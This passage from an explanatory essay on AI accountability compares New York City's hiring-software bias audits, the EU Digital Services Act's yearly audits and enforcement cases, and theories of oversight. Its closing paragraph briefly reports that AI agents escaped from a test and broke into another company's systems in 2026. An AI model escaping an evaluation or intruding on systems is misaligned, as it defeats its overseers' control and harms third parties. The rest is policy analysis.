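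Employers have a plausible financial reason to hold back bad results. A low ratio on a public website is useful evidence for anyone who wants to sue the employer for discrimination. The city's penalty for not publishing is at most $1,500 per violation per day, or $547,500 a year for one continuous violation, and a discrimination case can cost much more. Wright and colleagues cannot prove that employers held back bad results, but they think their data look the way they would if employers had.

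Gerchick and colleagues later gathered every audit they could find up to November 2024, 116 in total, and 53% contained at least one ratio below 0.8. This less flattering result is compatible with the Cornell study's. The 386 ratios in that study came from just 13 reports, about 30 in each, and a single low ratio is enough to put an audit in the 53%. Still, the larger collection shows that some employers do publish unfavourable numbers.

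Publication had few consequences. Gerchick and colleagues knew of no enforcement action under the law when they wrote their paper. A low ratio does not violate the law, so the city department that enforces it has nothing to punish. The federal agency that handles job discrimination could investigate, but it normally starts from a complaint, and a rejected candidate would first have to find and understand the audit.

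### Who checked the audits

The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection enforces Local Law 144 mainly by responding to complaints. The New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, examined how well this worked between July 2023 and June 2025. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that 75% of the test calls the comptroller's staff made to the city's information line about hiring tools never reached the department.

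The department had also reviewed the audits that 32 companies had posted, and found one problem. The comptroller's staff reviewed the same audits and found at least 17 potential problems. The difference came from how each group read them. The department had not used its own enforcement workbook or consulted the city's technology office.

The department agreed to most of the comptroller's recommendations. It will train staff to handle complaints and, where appropriate, interview employers and ask them to demonstrate their tools, which would give it evidence beyond the posted summary. According to WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026), the department has a new commissioner, a larger budget, more staff and a division for data analysis, and algorithmic decision-making is one of its early priorities. Better enforcement should uncover more faulty audits, but employers that decided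 the law did not apply to them will be harder to catch, because the department would have to find out how much weight their recruiters give to a score.

### False reassurance

A weak audit can do harm if people trust it and stop looking for problems. The audits under Local Law 144 do not prove that hiring software is free from racial and gender bias, and some barely concern the software. Yet when the law took effect, some news reports said that companies would have to prove their software was free from such bias.

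If an employer has too little data from real use, the law lets the auditor use test data. Gerchick and colleagues found audits in which the applicants' scores came from a random number generator. Random scores put about half of any large group above the median, so the impact ratios are close to 1 however biased the real tool is. An auditor can also pool data from several employers that use the same software. A company can therefore post an audit that includes few or none of its own applicants, even if it sets a much higher passing score than the other employers.

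Missing information about applicants is a more common problem. Many people do not state their race or sex, and 83% of the audits left out some applicants for this reason. To see how much this could matter, Gerchick and colleagues calculated the range within which a group's true selection rate could lie:

selected / (applied + x) ≤ true rate ≤ (selected + x) / (applied + x)

Here x is the number of applicants whose group the auditor doesn't know. In the earlier example, the tool advanced 40 of 100 women. If there were 20 more applicants of unknown sex and all were women, the women's rate would be 40/120, or 0.33, had the tool rejected them all, and 60/120, or 0.5, had it advanced them all. With the men's rate still at 0.5, the impact ratio could be anywhere from 0.67 to 1, although the audit would report 0.8.

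If the missing applicants all belonged to one group, 70% of the impact ratios could have been below 0.8 in the audits that gave the necessary figures. That assumption is unlikely and deliberately extreme. If the missing applicants were distributed like the known ones, the share would fall to 28%, which is still a lot for documents meant to show whether a tool is biased.

The published audits did not always convey this uncertainty. One report used only test data and marked every result green, for "clear". Another auditor said that tools had "passed", even when it lacked demographic data for the vast majority of applicants. Gerchick and colleagues found no published audit in which that auditor had failed a tool.

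Employers, as well as job seekers, can be misled. A company that buys software because it passed the seller's audit may see no reason to examine its own hiring, and could later face a discrimination claim that it could have foreseen from its own records. DLA Piper advises employers not to assume that a seller's audit complies even with Local Law 144.

Some improvements would cost little. Gerchick and colleagues want employers to send every audit to the enforcement agency, which would publish them in one place, in a standard format, and keep older audits available. Some employers now post each year's audit at the same web address, which erases the previous one and makes it hard to see whether a tool has improved.

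### Yearly audits under the Digital Services Act

The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) gives a company less room to decide that the rules do not apply to it. The European Commission designates platforms and search engines as "very large" if they have at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Each year these companies must assess the risks of their services, including risks from the algorithms that recommend posts and select advertisements, and take measures to reduce those risks.

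Article 37 requires each company to pay for an independent audit at least once a year. The auditor reaches a conclusion on each duty and gives an overall opinion, which can be positive, positive with comments, or negative. One failed duty makes the overall opinion negative, so the separate conclusions are more informative. If the opinion is not fully positive, the company has a month to explain how it will follow the auditor's recommendations, or why it won't. The Commission receives the complete report, but the company may remove confidential information from the public version.

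Under Article 40, researchers have been able to apply to a national regulator for platforms' non-public data since October 2025. They must be independent of commercial interests, able to protect the data, and willing to publish their results free of charge. A platform can object that a request would reveal trade secrets, but it must then propose another way to provide what the researchers need. Researchers can also ask platforms directly for data that is already public, such as posts and view counts, in a form they can analyse.

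In December 2025 the European Commission fined the platform X €120 million, partly for not giving researchers proper access to public data. X's other breaches were a misleading verification badge and an inadequate archive of advertisements. The Commission could penalize X for blocking access, the first stage of accountability, without proving what researchers would have found. New York City would find it hard to do the same to an employer that says it has no tool to audit.

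Other cases have concerned how well companies assessed and reduced their risks. Sarah K (2026), in *What the first half of 2026 tells us about DSA enforcement*, a review for the campaign group Center for Countering Digital Hate, describes the EU as testing these risk assessments. The European Commission preliminarily found that the shopping platform Temu did too little about the risk of illegal products (*Commission preliminarily finds Temu in breach of the Digital Services Act*). The Commission had evidence from test purchases, so it did not have to rely on Temu's own account. In July 2026 it fined another shopping platform, AliExpress, €550 million for failing to control the sale of unsafe or illegal products (Chávarri, 2026, *La Comisión Europea multa con 550 millones a AliExpress*). In November it announced preliminary findings against TikTok, according to a post by the European Commission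 (2026).

In the most recent and most instructive case for audits, the European Commission preliminarily found on 3 December 2026 that Meta had failed to protect Facebook and Instagram users from scam advertisements, some of which used AI-generated images of public figures. The Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act* (2026) reports that millions of these advertisements had been shown billions of times in the EU. Meta had identified the risk in its own reports, but the risk remained largely unchanged across the first four yearly assessments.

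Meta therefore disclosed the problem, at least in outline, year after year, and the law also required yearly audits. If the Commission is right, neither the reports nor the audits were enough to make the company fix it. The Commission opened its proceedings in April 2024 and took more than two and a half years to reach a preliminary view on these advertisements. Meta can now see the file and reply. If the Commission confirms its findings, it can fine Meta up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover.

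A case can also end without a fine. Meta, for example, agreed to make it easier for users to report illegal content and to challenge its decisions about their posts (European Commission, *Commission accepts Meta’s commitments under the DSA to simplify reporting illegal content*). Such an agreement may help users sooner than a long dispute would. It also makes users' complaints more likely to reach someone who can act on them.

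### Alarms and patrols

In the 1980s the political scientists Mathew McCubbins and Thomas Schwartz distinguished two ways of overseeing an organisation. An overseer can patrol, looking for breaches on its own initiative, as the Commission did with its test purchases on Temu. Or it can wait for outsiders to raise the alarm, as New York City's department did. Patrols need staff, but they can find problems that nobody has noticed. Relying on alarms is much cheaper for the overseer, but it only works when outsiders can see that something is wrong.

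Busuioc and colleagues use this distinction to criticise confidentiality in the draft AI Act. They expected its short-staffed authorities to depend on alarms, mostly from providers. The right to complain in the final Act partly addresses this criticism, but people who have never seen a test report or records will often have nothing specific to complain about.

Confidentiality also prevents the authority from warning the public. Suppose the provider of the loan model gives the bank's supervisor a test report showing a ten-point gap between women and men. The supervisor is busy and files the report without acting on it. A consumer group would have made the gap public, a member of parliament would have asked about it, and a refused applicant's lawyer would have used it in court, but none of them has the report. They don't even know the supervisor has it, so they can't criticise the supervisor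 for doing nothing.

The Dutch case is a good argument for alarms. The tax authority did not correct itself when its own adviser told it to, and the courts upheld many of its decisions for years. People outside the authority, who had only partial information, kept raising the matter until bodies with legal powers examined the source material. New York's experience shows that alarms are less useful when most of the calls go to the wrong office.

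### Does confidentiality secure fuller disclosure?

The main argument for confidentiality is that companies will tell an authority more if the public cannot read it. Local Law 144 provides some evidence for this. Employers apparently paid for audits but withheld them because publishing them, as the law required, could help people sue. Wright and colleagues cite economic research that predicts this behavior, since companies self-report when it costs them less than staying silent. If employers could have filed the audits confidentially with the city, it might have received the worst ones too.

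Confidentiality may also make documents more candid. An engineer who expects journalists to read a risk assessment has a reason to write it vaguely, but an authority that wants to know about a model's weaknesses needs the detail engineers would give each other.

This argument is strongest where disclosure is voluntary or easy to avoid. An authority that can demand records, inspect premises and fine a company for misleading answers has less need to offer secrecy in return. The argument also assumes that the authority will act on what it receives. The New York department had 32 audits and found one problem. Researchers and the comptroller could see how little it was checking because the audits were public. If the filings had been confidential, the researchers could not have seen this, and the public would have depended on the comptroller alone.

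A law could require companies to file the full audit with the authority and publish the main figures, as the DSA roughly does. Another option is a safe harbour, under which nobody could use a published audit as evidence against the company that posted it. Wright and colleagues note that no federal body has offered employers one. A safe harbour would remove much of the reason to hide a bad result, but it would also take useful evidence away from people who had suffered discrimination, so it would probably have to expire if the employer did not fix the problem.

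### What the consequences depended on

| Case | Information | Questioning | Judgement | Consequences |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Dutch childcare benefits | Hidden from families; later, internal records | Ombudsman, press, parliament, data protection authority | Unlawful and discriminatory | Compensation, fines, resignation of the government |
| Local Law 144 | Summaries, from employers that chose to post them | Weak at the department; stronger by researchers and the comptroller | No standard for the results | Promised reforms at the department |
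| X and researchers | Access withheld | European Commission | Breach of the duty to give access | Part of a €120 million fine |
| Meta and scam advertisements | Four yearly risk assessments, plus an investigation | European Commission | Preliminary finding of a breach | None yet |

The Dutch fines for discrimination depended on source material, because someone had to see which data the tax authority held and how the algorithm used them. The Ombudsman's report and the early press coverage, however, started with individual families. The families also described what the repayment demands had done to their lives, which the algorithm's records could not show. The €30,000 payments compensated for that harm more than for any fault in the software.

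In New York, individual accounts played almost no part. Wright and colleagues knew of no complaints when they published their study. Rejected candidates rarely know why they were rejected, and may not know that software was involved. The researchers and the comptroller could tell from published summaries that the audits and the city's checks were poor, but not whether any particular employer had discriminated.

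The cases also differ in why good information did not lead to action. The Dutch memo went to managers who did not want to act on it. New York's low impact ratios were public, but no rule set a threshold for what was too low. Meta's risk assessments went to an authority that could act but took years to do so. More disclosure would have helped most in the Dutch case, where parliament could have acted on the memo in 2017. A threshold would have helped more than disclosure in New York, as would a faster investigation in Meta's case.

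A law that defines incidents narrowly can leave some unreported, so no consequences follow from disclosure. Goyal and colleagues point out that California's SB 53 did not require a report after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems in 2026. The law's definition centers on death, injury and catastrophic risk from what a model does outside an evaluation, and these agents had escaped from a test.
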